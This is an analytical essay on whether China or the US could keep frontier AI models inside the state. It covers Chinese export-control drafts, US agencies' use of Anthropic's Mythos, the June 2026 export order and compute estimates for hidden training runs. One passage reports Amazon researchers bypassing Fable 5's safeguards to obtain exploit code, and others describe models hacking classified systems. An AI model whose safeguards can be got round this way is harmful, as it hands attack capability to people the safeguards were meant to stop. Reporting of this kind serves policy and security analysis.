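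DeepSeek had refused outside money for years. It changed its mind to pay for computing capacity and better employee benefits, according to the Reuters story in AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b*. The change matters more than the ownership percentages, because a company that needs the state's money for its next training run has a reason to please officials even if the state owns very little of it. The chairmen of the two US House committees similarly write in the foreword to their November report, on the House Homeland Security Committee's website, that leading Chinese companies survive heavy losses with help from state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute.

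The state also invests in many other AI companies. Investors with government links took part in more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025, compared with fewer than 10 a year before 2018, according to PitchBook figures in JawaPos' *Tiongkok Perkuat Kendali Modal Negara atas DeepSeek dan Startup AI* (2026). Most of those deals probably had little to do with secret models. American pension funds own shares in nearly every large American company without deciding what those companies sell, and China's pension fund may be just as passive an investor in Moonshot.

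### The 2026 proposals to restrict exports

On 7 July 2026 Reuters reported that officials were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. The commerce ministry had led a month of talks with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The limits could apply to closed and open-weight models, including unreleased ones, according to Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*. One of Reuters' anonymous sources said officials had also suggested making leaks of AI technology an offence under national security law. Under such a law, an employee who told a journalist about a withheld model might go to prison.

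Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) suggests that Beijing wanted to control access to advanced models, much as Washington had with Claude Mythos. By late July, officials were also considering a milder plan, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. Under this plan, foreigners could no longer download the best models' weights but could still use the models online.

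The ministries of commerce and science published a draft on 16 October. It would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of controlled exports, six of them banned outright and seventeen requiring a licence. The weights and source code of a large model would need a licence if the model met any one of these conditions, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026):

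- **Training compute of at least 10²⁶ FLOP.** No Chinese model had reached this by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth of it.
- **At least two trillion parameters**, or individual weights. Four Chinese models had this many, including Kimi K3.
- **A place in the world's top ten** in a public ranking of overall performance, usage, safety, training efficiency or some other measure. The draft doesn't name the rankings, so officials would have a lot of discretion.

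The size condition would soon cover most of the best Chinese models. In September Alibaba announced plans for models with five to ten trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a summary by the law firm Akin, describes a separate entry that would require a licence for some AI technology that finds software flaws, the skill that made Mythos alarming.

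The draft also has large exemptions. It leaves out technology that is already public, and exports involving open-source AI could get automatic licences. The controls would not cover access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). Comments closed on 15 November, and on 3 December the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still described the rules as a proposal, in *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026).

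One part took effect immediately, on 16 October. Companies must now register with the commerce ministry before exporting any technology on the draft list, including by licensing a model's weights to foreign users, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). Registration is not a licence and gives the ministry no general power to refuse. The form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases, according to ChinaTalk.

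These rules would keep technology from foreigners, but a model that foreigners can't download isn't necessarily secret. If Moonshot trained a model with three trillion parameters and the ministry refused it a licence, Moonshot could still sell online access to customers in Shanghai and São Paulo, and CAISI could still query the model and measure its ability. China's best models would then be available on much the same terms as Anthropic's. To keep a model inside the state, Beijing would also have to stop the company from selling it to Chinese customers, which nothing in the draft does.

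Under the rules, however, officials would learn about strong models earlier, because a company has to describe a technology before it can get a licence to export it. The rules also build on a case in which Beijing stopped a transfer. Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, but the deal was undone after a Chinese security review. This kept Manus's technology out of American ownership while leaving its products available to users.

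Going further would have drawbacks for Beijing. Semafor's *China mulls curbing foreign access to its AI models* points out that restrictions could undermine Beijing's offer of cheap open models to poorer countries. The draft rules may even speed up releases for a while, because models published before they become final would be exempt.

### ChinaTalk's scenarios

In their July article, the four ChinaTalk writers imagined a Chinese equivalent of Mythos, which they called GLM 6. They described three scenarios for what Beijing might do with it, and each writer estimated how likely each scenario was.

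In the open-release scenario, Z.ai publishes the weights within hours of the announcement. Security experts then discover how good the model is at hacking. Officials decide it isn't dangerous enough to suppress, but they check later models much more strictly.

With staged access, ministries and important state companies such as the electricity operator State Grid get the model first. They use it to repair their own systems, while the Ministry of State Security uses it to search for ways into foreign ones. Officials keep extending the evaluation because none wants to be blamed if something goes wrong after release. Trusted companies get access after some months, and a weakened version eventually reaches the public.

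In the last story the state keeps the full model indefinitely. Z.ai installs it inside government bodies, including the military, and sells the public a version with reduced hacking ability. In return the company receives a generous contract and a share of other developers' compute. Foreigners hear only rumours until cyberattacks on weakly defended countries increase.

| Writer | Open release | Staged access | Held inside the state |
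|---|---|---|---|
| Aqib | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Jordan Schneider | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Lily | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene Zhang | 30% | 25% | 45% |

These are informed guesses by colleagues who had been arguing with one another, and they aren't based on a model or a set of past cases. The reasons are more useful than the numbers. Aqib gives most weight to the fact that Chinese officials had recently allowed strong models to be released. Lily doubts that the Party would expect state involvement to improve on what private companies had already achieved. She also notes that the people with enough technical knowledge to advise the leadership have their own interests in the AI race. Schneider expects tighter regulation and small state shareholdings but not full nationalisation. Zhang relies more on the Party's habits. She thinks an unsupervised release doesn't suit a deeply conservative government,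 and that officials' growing emphasis on prevention means they intend to act before a risk spreads.

The writers may also be estimating slightly different things. Schneider calls the last scenario "nationalization", a drastic step, whereas Zhang is mostly thinking of a secret model, which a company could supply without being nationalized. Zhang adds that nobody outside would find out if her favoured outcome happened, so a lack of news could never count against her estimate.

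They disagree less about whether China's security services would get to use the model before the public does, which matters more to anyone defending a network. This happens in both the staged and the closed scenario. Adding those two columns gives 55 per cent for Aqib, 65 for Lily, 70 for Zhang and 80 for Schneider, so all four thought it more likely than not. A head start of a few months might be enough to break into a great many systems.

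### What has happened since

The evidence from actual releases supports Aqib's view. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, like Kimi K3, came out without visible intervention. A stronger test came in September 2026, when, according to the House chairmen's foreword, an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview. If that comparison is right, the situation the ChinaTalk writers were trying to predict had partly arrived within about two months.

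The comparison covers only one skill, and the chairmen had a reason to feature it because they want restrictions on Chinese models. Chinese officials may also not have recognised what the model could do. The October draft has an entry on finding software flaws, which resembles the stricter checks that follow the open release in ChinaTalk's story. But the commerce ministry had been discussing controls since about June, so the September model can't have started the process.

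Companies' need for revenue also makes it harder to withhold a model. Z.ai has been listed in Hong Kong since January 2026, and its shareholders expect sales. A ministry could compensate a company for a lost launch, but this would be expensive compared with the military's ordinary spending. The PLA contracts with published prices that CSET counted over two years total about a thirtieth of what DeepSeek raised in October. Even without a state order, commercial pressure can lead a company to stop releasing its models' weights, and Schneider notes that some Chinese developers have already done so to earn more.

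Leaders may also doubt that a company would keep making breakthroughs under state control. This is a good reason not to absorb Z.ai, since its best researchers might leave or lose interest. The concern applies much less to borrowing a finished model for three months, because the company has already done the work and can go back to its customers afterwards.

### Signs of a shift

If Beijing started to keep the best models for itself, outsiders might notice some of the following:

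- The Cyberspace Administration requires companies to report hacking ability, or to hand over a copy of each model, before release.
- The final export rules drop the automatic licences for open-source AI, or officials stop a company from offering a strong model online even inside China.
- A new model is much better than the last one at mathematics and programming but no better at finding software flaws. Those skills usually improve together, so a gap would suggest that somebody had removed or hidden one of them.
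- State investors in DeepSeek or Moonshot gain board seats, or special shares that let them block decisions.
- Several well-known researchers at one company stop publishing at about the same time, without moving to a competitor.
- Other developers give up chips to one company and delay their own models.
- Military units that used to ask for DeepSeek by name stop doing so, although they are still buying servers for language models.

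Most of these signs have innocent explanations. A company might remove hacking skills because it fears bad publicity, and its researchers might stop publishing to protect trade secrets. It would be harder to find an innocent explanation if chips were moved to one company while its researchers stopped publishing. Staged access would leave far fewer signs. Developers often test a model for weeks before launching it, and a security service could use the model during those weeks without changing the launch date.

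## What American and allied intelligence agencies build and borrow

American intelligence agencies can borrow the strongest models anyone has released, because the companies that make them are in the United States. They also leave a fuller public record than China's security services do, because members of Congress write open letters, customers sue, and officials give speeches. Most of that record is about agencies adapting or testing companies' models, and very little is about training. In June 2026, the US government briefly decided who could use a company's best model.

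### What the agencies have built

Four systems come closest to being AI that an American or allied agency built or commissioned for its own use, and none is a frontier model.

| System | Agency | Date | Data | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentient | National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites | Research from about 2010 | Satellite pictures and other intelligence | Deciding where satellites should look next |
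| Geospatial model | US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | Request to companies in December 2023 | Pictures from satellites and from the ground | Answering questions about places |
| Osiris | CIA | In wide use by May 2024 | Unclassified public or commercial data | Summaries and answers for thousands of analysts |
| Arabic language model | Israel's Unit 8200 | In training in 2024 | Millions of intercepted conversations | Answering questions about people under surveillance |

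The CIA developed Osiris but did not train the models it uses. Bajak (2024), in *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT*, reports that Osiris runs on several commercial models, which the agency's technology chief, Nand Mulchandani, would not name. The CIA was acting as a customer, trying every major model and committing to none because they kept overtaking one another. Mulchandani also declined to say whether the CIA used generative AI for anything major on its classified networks, so Osiris is weak evidence of how the agency uses AI there.

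Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, is the clearest case of an agency training a language model on its own secret data. The Guardian and +972 Magazine reported the project in March 2025. Much of the Arabic on the internet is formal written Arabic, so an agency that listens to phone calls has spoken Arabic data that no company can buy. Work sped up after Hamas's attack in October 2023, when reservists from large technology companies joined the unit. It is unclear whether the unit trained the model from scratch or fine-tuned an existing one.

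Either way, the intercepts were small by industry standards. Ten million conversations of a thousand words each would total ten billion words, while leading models of the time were trained on more than ten trillion words or parts of words. A model trained on the intercepts could be better than GPT-4 at following phone calls in Gaza but much worse at nearly everything else.

Sentient is older than modern chatbots and, unlike them, can't write code or summarise a treaty. The Verge described it in 2019, partly from documents that the National Reconnaissance Office had released. If a radar satellite detects a ship leaving port at night, software of this kind can schedule another satellite to photograph it after sunrise, which could matter a good deal in a war.

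The geospatial agency asked companies to make its model, so it would be funding and directing the work. Its director of innovation, Mark Munsell, told Bajak that existing models did not understand the basics of geography and that the government had modelled and labelled only about 3 per cent of the planet. That figure suggests that preparing the training data would take a lot of work. Like the PLA's requests, the agency's request doesn't show that a supplier delivered anything.

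One older case of an agency using generative AI sounds more like the hidden lead that people suspect, but researchers outside government already had the technique. In 2019, three years before ChatGPT, the Defense Intelligence Agency's contractor Rhombus Power used generative AI to summarise evidence about Chinese fentanyl traffickers. OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes passable paragraphs, the same year.

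The NSA and GCHQ, which kept their cryptography secret for years, would be the obvious candidates to have a secret model. Leaked documents that The Intercept published in 2015 describe NSA software that turned phone calls into searchable text. In 2021, GCHQ set out plans to use AI for jobs such as translation. Neither agency has publicly described training its own large language model, but they probably wouldn't disclose it if they had.

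### Commercial models on secret networks

In May 2024 Microsoft offered OpenAI's GPT-4 for top-secret networks, although the product still needed official approval. Anthropic's Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks through a deal that year with Palantir, which ran the software platform, and Amazon, which ran the cloud servers. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes Claude as one of very few language models approved for those networks until early 2026. The Pentagon's own platform, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 and gained more than a million users, but in April 2026 it still handled only unclassified work.

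PLA units are doing much the same when they ask contractors to install DeepSeek on an isolated network. The Pentagon's use of Claude should be interpreted in the same way as the PLA notices requesting this work.

Government customers can also get versions that refuse less. Anthropic announced its Claude Gov models for American national security agencies in June 2025 and said they were less likely to refuse when working with classified material. An analyst who asks for a summary of an intercepted bomb recipe needs an answer, but a public chatbot should probably decline. Similarly, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and only selected partners can use it. Removing safeguards lets people use more of a model's existing abilities without adding new ones.

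An agency that uses a company's model also has to agree terms with the company. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic wanted to rule out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The talks broke down, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued. The Pentagon would have had much less reason for the dispute if it had had an equally good model of its own.

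### Why one model for a whole agency is hard to build

An intelligence agency could in theory train a model on all its reports and give it to every analyst. But agencies divide their secrets into compartments, and people may read only what they need for their jobs. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs the AI company Unstructured, told German that with such a model, compartmentalisation "goes out the window". An analyst who studies Iraq, for example, does not need to know the names of agents in China. If the model were trained on both sets of reports, its weights would contain traces of both, and a cleverly worded question might bring out the names.

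Developers can't reliably fix this afterwards. John Beieler, the head of AI at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, told Bajak that nobody can delete a single piece of information from a language model and guarantee that it is gone. The agency could train a separate model for each combination of compartments an analyst might be cleared to see, but just ten compartments have 1,023 combinations. It could instead train one model per compartment, but then no model could connect a shipment in one compartment with a bank transfer in another, and finding such connections is a large part of why the agency wants a model.

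Agencies therefore tend to keep secrets out of the training and let the model look them up, a method called retrieval-augmented generation:

1. Software splits the agency's reports into passages and turns each one into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. An analyst asks how many American warships are in the Persian Gulf. The software converts the question in the same way and finds the closest passages, searching only the library that this analyst may read.
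3. It sends those passages and the question to a commercial model on a secure server.
4. The model writes an answer from the passages, and the system often deletes the session afterwards.

The secrets never enter the weights, so someone without clearance cannot get them out of the model.

The Pentagon has nevertheless discussed training language models on secret data, according to a news report that German mentions. The idea drew immediate criticism. If the Pentagon fine-tuned a company's model on this data, it would still be adapting someone else's work, but the result would contain knowledge the company had never seen.

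Compartments are much less of an obstacle for a small team. Fifty people all cleared for everything in the training data can safely share one model. A model that finds software flaws trains mostly on public code and doesn't need agents' names. Compartments are a good reason to doubt that every CIA analyst will soon have one model trained on all the agency's secrets, but they do little to weaken the suspicion that a few people somewhere have an excellent hacking model.

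### Early access to models that can hack

The best evidence against that suspicion, at least for the NSA, is that the agency uses a company's hacking model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos even though the Pentagon, its parent department, had blacklisted the company. By June about six Anthropic engineers were working at the NSA to apply Mythos to intelligence work, according to Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times* (2026), a summary of that newspaper's reporting. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and nobody has confirmed whether the NSA uses Mythos to attack foreign systems.

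An agency with a better hacking model than Mythos would have less need for outside engineers to help it run Mythos. It might still want Mythos to learn what attackers will soon have, but it could do that by testing the model without building it into intelligence work. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reports that the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wanted access to "all the models".

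Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director told him that Mythos had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours (Defense One, 2026). This is the most dramatic account of what the model can do, but it is second-hand and doesn't show how much access Mythos had at the start. If it is roughly right, either the government's existing tools had missed the weaknesses Mythos exploited, or they had found them and nobody had fixed them.

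Britain depends on American companies even more. Axios reported that the NSA's British counterparts have said they get Mythos through the AI Security Institute. The US government could cut off that access by order, and in June 2026 it issued such an order covering all foreigners.

### The June 2026 order

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the NSA a formal role in companies' model releases. The Federal Register text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instructs officials to create "a classified benchmarking process" for models' hacking abilities, though some news reports said only that the tests "may be" classified. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

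The order also set up a voluntary arrangement in which a developer can give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it, and can then work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing of AI models.

Leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to a detailed framework at the White House on 4 August. The government has kept it private, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. It reportedly covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, and Nolan's source said neither condition was clearly defined. Companies may have to limit their employees' access to a model during the review. Open-weight models seem to be exempt, which would leave out most of the Chinese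 models that worry Washington. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unknown whether companies may still share covered models with foreign governments, which may be the most important issue for GCHQ.

In ChinaTalk's staged-access scenario, Chinese ministries use a model for some months before the public can. The American arrangement is similar and gives the government a 30-day head start over other partners, but the order is public and companies may decline. The order also calls for limits on how officials use a model during the review, though the public has not seen them. The NSA breaks into foreign computers as well as protecting American ones, and outsiders cannot check that it uses the 30 days only for testing.

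Companies may also find it hard to decline. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Events in June support this view. On the 26th, weeks before the framework existed, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI's main rival was under export controls at the time.

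The order also moves some testing out of public view. In a letter to two White House officials, Senator Ted Budd raised reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Office of Sen. Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). CAISI later published results on China's GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so any ban was not complete.

### Eighteen days of export controls

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish the letter when it took effect. Bloomberg saw a copy, and News Times' *Lutnick's letter to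 Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties without explaining why the restrictions were necessary.

The legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. The Commerce Department can put temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and it can require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will get hold of a product. But a user in Canada who types a question into Claude receives an answer, not the model. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to let the department control remote access. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing that the department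 had exceeded its powers.

The facts were also in dispute. Officials acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic replied that every model it tested could write the same code, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but if the Amazon report were public, the result would be easy to check, because anyone can download Kimi. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked for the department's technical evaluations. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told the House that other agencies had not reviewed the decision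 and did not need to.

On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, in a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reported that he reserved the right to change the licence requirements later. Four days later he announced on X that the controls "are withdrawn", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. By September anyone could use the next version of Fable, but only vetted partners could use the next version of Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The government still bases its reviews on the June order.

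In June 2026 the American government came closer to taking control of a private frontier model than Beijing is publicly known to have come. It only restricted access, however, and nothing public suggests that it took the weights or kept the model for itself. Defense One reported that the controls threatened to disrupt the NSA's own work with Mythos, so the government doesn't seem to have planned them carefully. Axios suggested that American companies might now be wary of showing their most capable models, for fear of further intervention.

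### Proposals for a state-led project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that the government go much further and set up a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. This is the best-known proposal for an American state project, but even it is a plan to fund and direct private companies. The government would sign long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Pentagon would give their supplies the highest priority rating.

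In April 2025 the consultancy Gladstone AI published *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report on how such a project might work, much of it about security. Gladstone warned that leading laboratories could not protect their models from a determined foreign government, and that data centres depended on parts made in China. One source described an attack costing about $20,000 that could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months or more. If Gladstone is right, China might be able to steal the results of a crash project built in today's data centres almost as soon as they were produced.

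By late 2026 there was no public sign that Congress had funded a Manhattan Project for AGI. An advisory commission's recommendation is weak evidence of what a government will do, as is a single clause in China's five-year plan. The administration has mostly chosen to work more closely with companies. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a June 2026 memorandum told security agencies to deepen their partnerships with them. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that in October Trump announced a group led by Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whose members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Despite its name, the group can only coordinate policy unless it is given engineers and chips.

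A state AI developer is more likely to emerge in the Department of Energy than in any intelligence agency. The department's Genesis Mission, which began in November 2025, uses national laboratories to train AI models for science. A month earlier, the department had announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, Solstice could do as much computation in about two months as Epoch AI estimates was used to train Grok 4. The department also runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, whose staff are used to secret work. But it announced both projects publicly and for civilian research, and one of the weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, arranged in 2025 to run an OpenAI model on its own supercomputer.

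### Developers or privileged users

On the public evidence, American and allied intelligence agencies get frontier AI models earlier and with fewer restrictions than other users, and they have growing influence over who else may use them. They train specialised systems themselves, as Unit 8200 did, but rely on companies for general-purpose models. In June, Anthropic promised to provide the US government with staff and "a significant compute allocation" for testing and research.

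Cryptography used to be the best example of agencies knowing more than outsiders. On 2 December 2026 the NSA and two other government bodies announced that American AI companies had recently told them of discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The agencies saw no immediate, widespread danger, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. The NSA may already have known about these weaknesses and kept quiet, as it did about the attack on DES in the 1970s, but companies were now finding weaknesses with their own models and reporting them to it.

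The NSA is reorganising, and one of its new mission centres will focus on AI. The centre should be fully operational in January 2027, according to ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026). If it spends its money on licences and software engineers, that would be consistent with American agencies being privileged users of AI. That view would be hard to reconcile with the NSA acquiring tens of thousands of chips for its own use or hiring several people who had led large training runs at OpenAI or Google, or with the Department of Energy closing Solstice to outside scientists for several months without saying why.

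## Whether a large training programme could be hidden

Training a model takes buildings full of chips and enough electricity to run them for months, although the finished model fits on a few disks. Whether outsiders would notice the training depends mainly on how many chips it needs, which can be roughly estimated.

### How much equipment a training run takes

A state that wanted to match the training of xAI's Grok 4 in 100 days would need about 145,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI estimates that the training took 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The H100, the usual yardstick for AI chips, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, but chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data from other chips. At an assumed 40 per cent of full speed, one chip would do about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds.

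xAI's Colossus data centre needed about 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 145,000 chips need about 217 megawatts. At $30,000 each they would cost $4.3 billion, before anyone had paid for the building. Smaller jobs need far less:

| | A run of Grok 4's size | A run one hundredth the size | Fine-tuning an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²¹ |
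| Chips | 145,000 | 1,450 | 256 |
| Time | 100 days | 100 days | 6 hours |
| Power | 217 MW | 2.2 MW | 0.4 MW |
| Cost of the chips | $4.3 billion | $43 million | $8 million |

The fine-tuning figures use the rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. DeepSeek-V3.2 uses about 37 billion of its weights on any one token, so fine-tuning it on ten billion tokens would take 6 × 37 billion × 10 billion, or about 2 × 10²¹ operations. Thirty-two ordinary AI servers, with eight chips each, could finish in about 12 hours even at half the assumed speed.

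Satellites would not pick out 32 servers, and a training run of 5 × 10²⁴ operations would also be easy to miss. Such a run is slightly larger than the one that produced DeepSeek-V3.2, a model that scores within a point of Grok 4. But developers with a hundred times as many chips could also use DeepSeek's methods, so a secret programme would probably have to go well beyond Grok 4 to lead the field in late 2026. If that took ten times as many operations as Grok 4, the programme would need 1.45 million chips and 2.2 gigawatts of power, about the output of two large nuclear reactors.

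The research before a large training run is harder to detect than the run itself. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) examines how governments could verify compliance with an international ban on some kinds of AI research. He cites an analysis of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Scher calls clusters of that size effectively undetectable. But he adds that the benefits of some of the most important recent improvements vary with scale, so a small team that invented a method in secret would still need many more chips to test it properly.

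### What a data centre looks like from above

A 217-megawatt data centre is hard to miss while it is being built. It needs large halls, a substation, high-voltage lines, backup generators and rows of cooling equipment, much of it outdoors. Analysts can follow the construction in commercial satellite images, much as the CIA followed Chinese factories in photographs from U-2 planes. Nearly all the electricity the site uses turns into heat, and infrared cameras on satellites can detect warm roofs and cooling towers. If the site removed that heat by evaporating water, it would lose about 7,500 tonnes a day.

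An analyst can estimate how much power the site could use from its substation and cooling equipment, and from that the largest number of chips it could run. The pictures don't show which chips are inside. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market with about 15 per cent of the arithmetic power of its best chip at the time. A hall with 145,000 H20s could look just like one with 145,000 H100s, but the example run would take nearly two years on the H20s instead of 100 days.

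The chips may also be switched off. From 2022, China encouraged companies to build server farms in remote provinces with plenty of energy, but there was little demand nearby and much of the hardware sat idle, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is converting farmland into data centers*. An infrared picture could help to distinguish a busy site from an idle one, but not a secret training run from a chatbot serving many users, because both heat the chips.

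Inspectors inside the building would have better data, but power readings alone might still not be enough. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024), both at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect it to be difficult to tell what chips are doing from measurements such as power use, at least when a well-resourced state is trying to mislead the inspectors. They think it could be feasible if inspectors also got temporary access to the code, because they could then learn what each kind of job looks like on their instruments.

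Anyone looking for a hidden training programme in China would have many buildings to check, since Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) counts more than 250 AI data centres that the country had built or announced. Satellites are good at finding large new buildings, but finding out what is in them takes other methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), lists satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods.

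### How many chips China has

A hidden programme would have to get its chips from China's total supply, so an accurate count of that supply would give an upper bound on the programme's size. The fullest public estimate, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (2026), converts every kind of chip into H100-equivalents by comparing peak speeds.

| Where the chips came from | Best estimate | Range |
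|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese manufacturers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Remote access to chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Legal imports are the most reliable figure because the sellers are public companies that publish their sales. Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the chips from Chinese manufacturers. For the other two categories, ChinaTalk used a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a plausible value for each unknown, calculates the total and repeats this 200,000 times to see which totals are common. The results depend heavily on which values the researcher considers plausible. When news broke of a plot to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China, the estimate for smuggling in 2025 rose from 240,000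 to 312,000.

ChinaTalk describes the total's range as 90 per cent confidence, but its ends are roughly the sum of the four low figures and the sum of the four high ones. The four estimates are unlikely to all be too high at once, so the total's range should be narrower if the separate ranges are right, though those could be wrong too. Nick Corvino, also writing for ChinaTalk, reached nearly the same total by working backwards from the chips that Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. ChinaTalk is still confident only that its number is right to within a factor of ten.

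A reader of the article pointed to a speech on a Chinese government website that put the country's AI computing power at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if officials measured it at the same precision as the example above. ChinaTalk's figure for chips inside China is 1.8 million.

Supplies have grown since then. *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed data centre chips in China in its third quarter of 2026, though it had stopped shipping them by mid-November. At $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips. Testimony published by the Hudson Institute in June cites an estimate that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, compared with the equivalent of 6.89 million made by American producers. A B300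 is equivalent to perhaps two and a half H100s, so even Huawei's higher figure comes to about 400,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects the gap to last at least until the end of the decade, even if Huawei and China's memory makers meet their targets.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission reached a similar view in its annual report of November 2026. It called the gap in compute "substantial" and attributed it largely to American export controls, Stan reports. The Commission also found that Chinese companies had used Nvidia chips remotely through data centres in countries such as Malaysia. Reuters identified computing projects in China worth more than $3 billion that run on restricted Nvidia chips, according to *Chip Nvidia, l'esercito cinese li cerca per le armi IA* (2026), an article from the Italian news agency AGI. If all of it were spent on chips at $30,000 each, $3 billion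 would buy 100,000 chips.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use the chips abroad for large training runs, because sending data over such a distance causes delays. The same reader disagreed, with good reason. In a training run the chips exchange data mainly with one another, so a cluster in Malaysia can work at full speed while its owner is in Beijing. A Chinese security service might still avoid such a cluster, because a foreign company would own the building and a foreign government could inspect it.

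The example run would need 145,000 chips, about 5 per cent of China's total or 8 per cent of those inside the country. The estimate of smuggled chips alone has a range of more than 1.1 million, nearly eight times the number the run needs. An analyst therefore cannot show that the run's chips are missing by subtracting the known companies' use from the national supply. But a run ten times as large would need about 80 per cent of the chips inside China, and the known companies would plainly run short.

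### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips through the supply chain instead of hoping to detect secret data centres. Methods for distributed training, which spreads one run over several data centres, are improving. A large run might use several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each, so monitors may have to watch quite small sites. But splitting the run does not reduce the total number of chips it needs, and only a few companies can make advanced chips.

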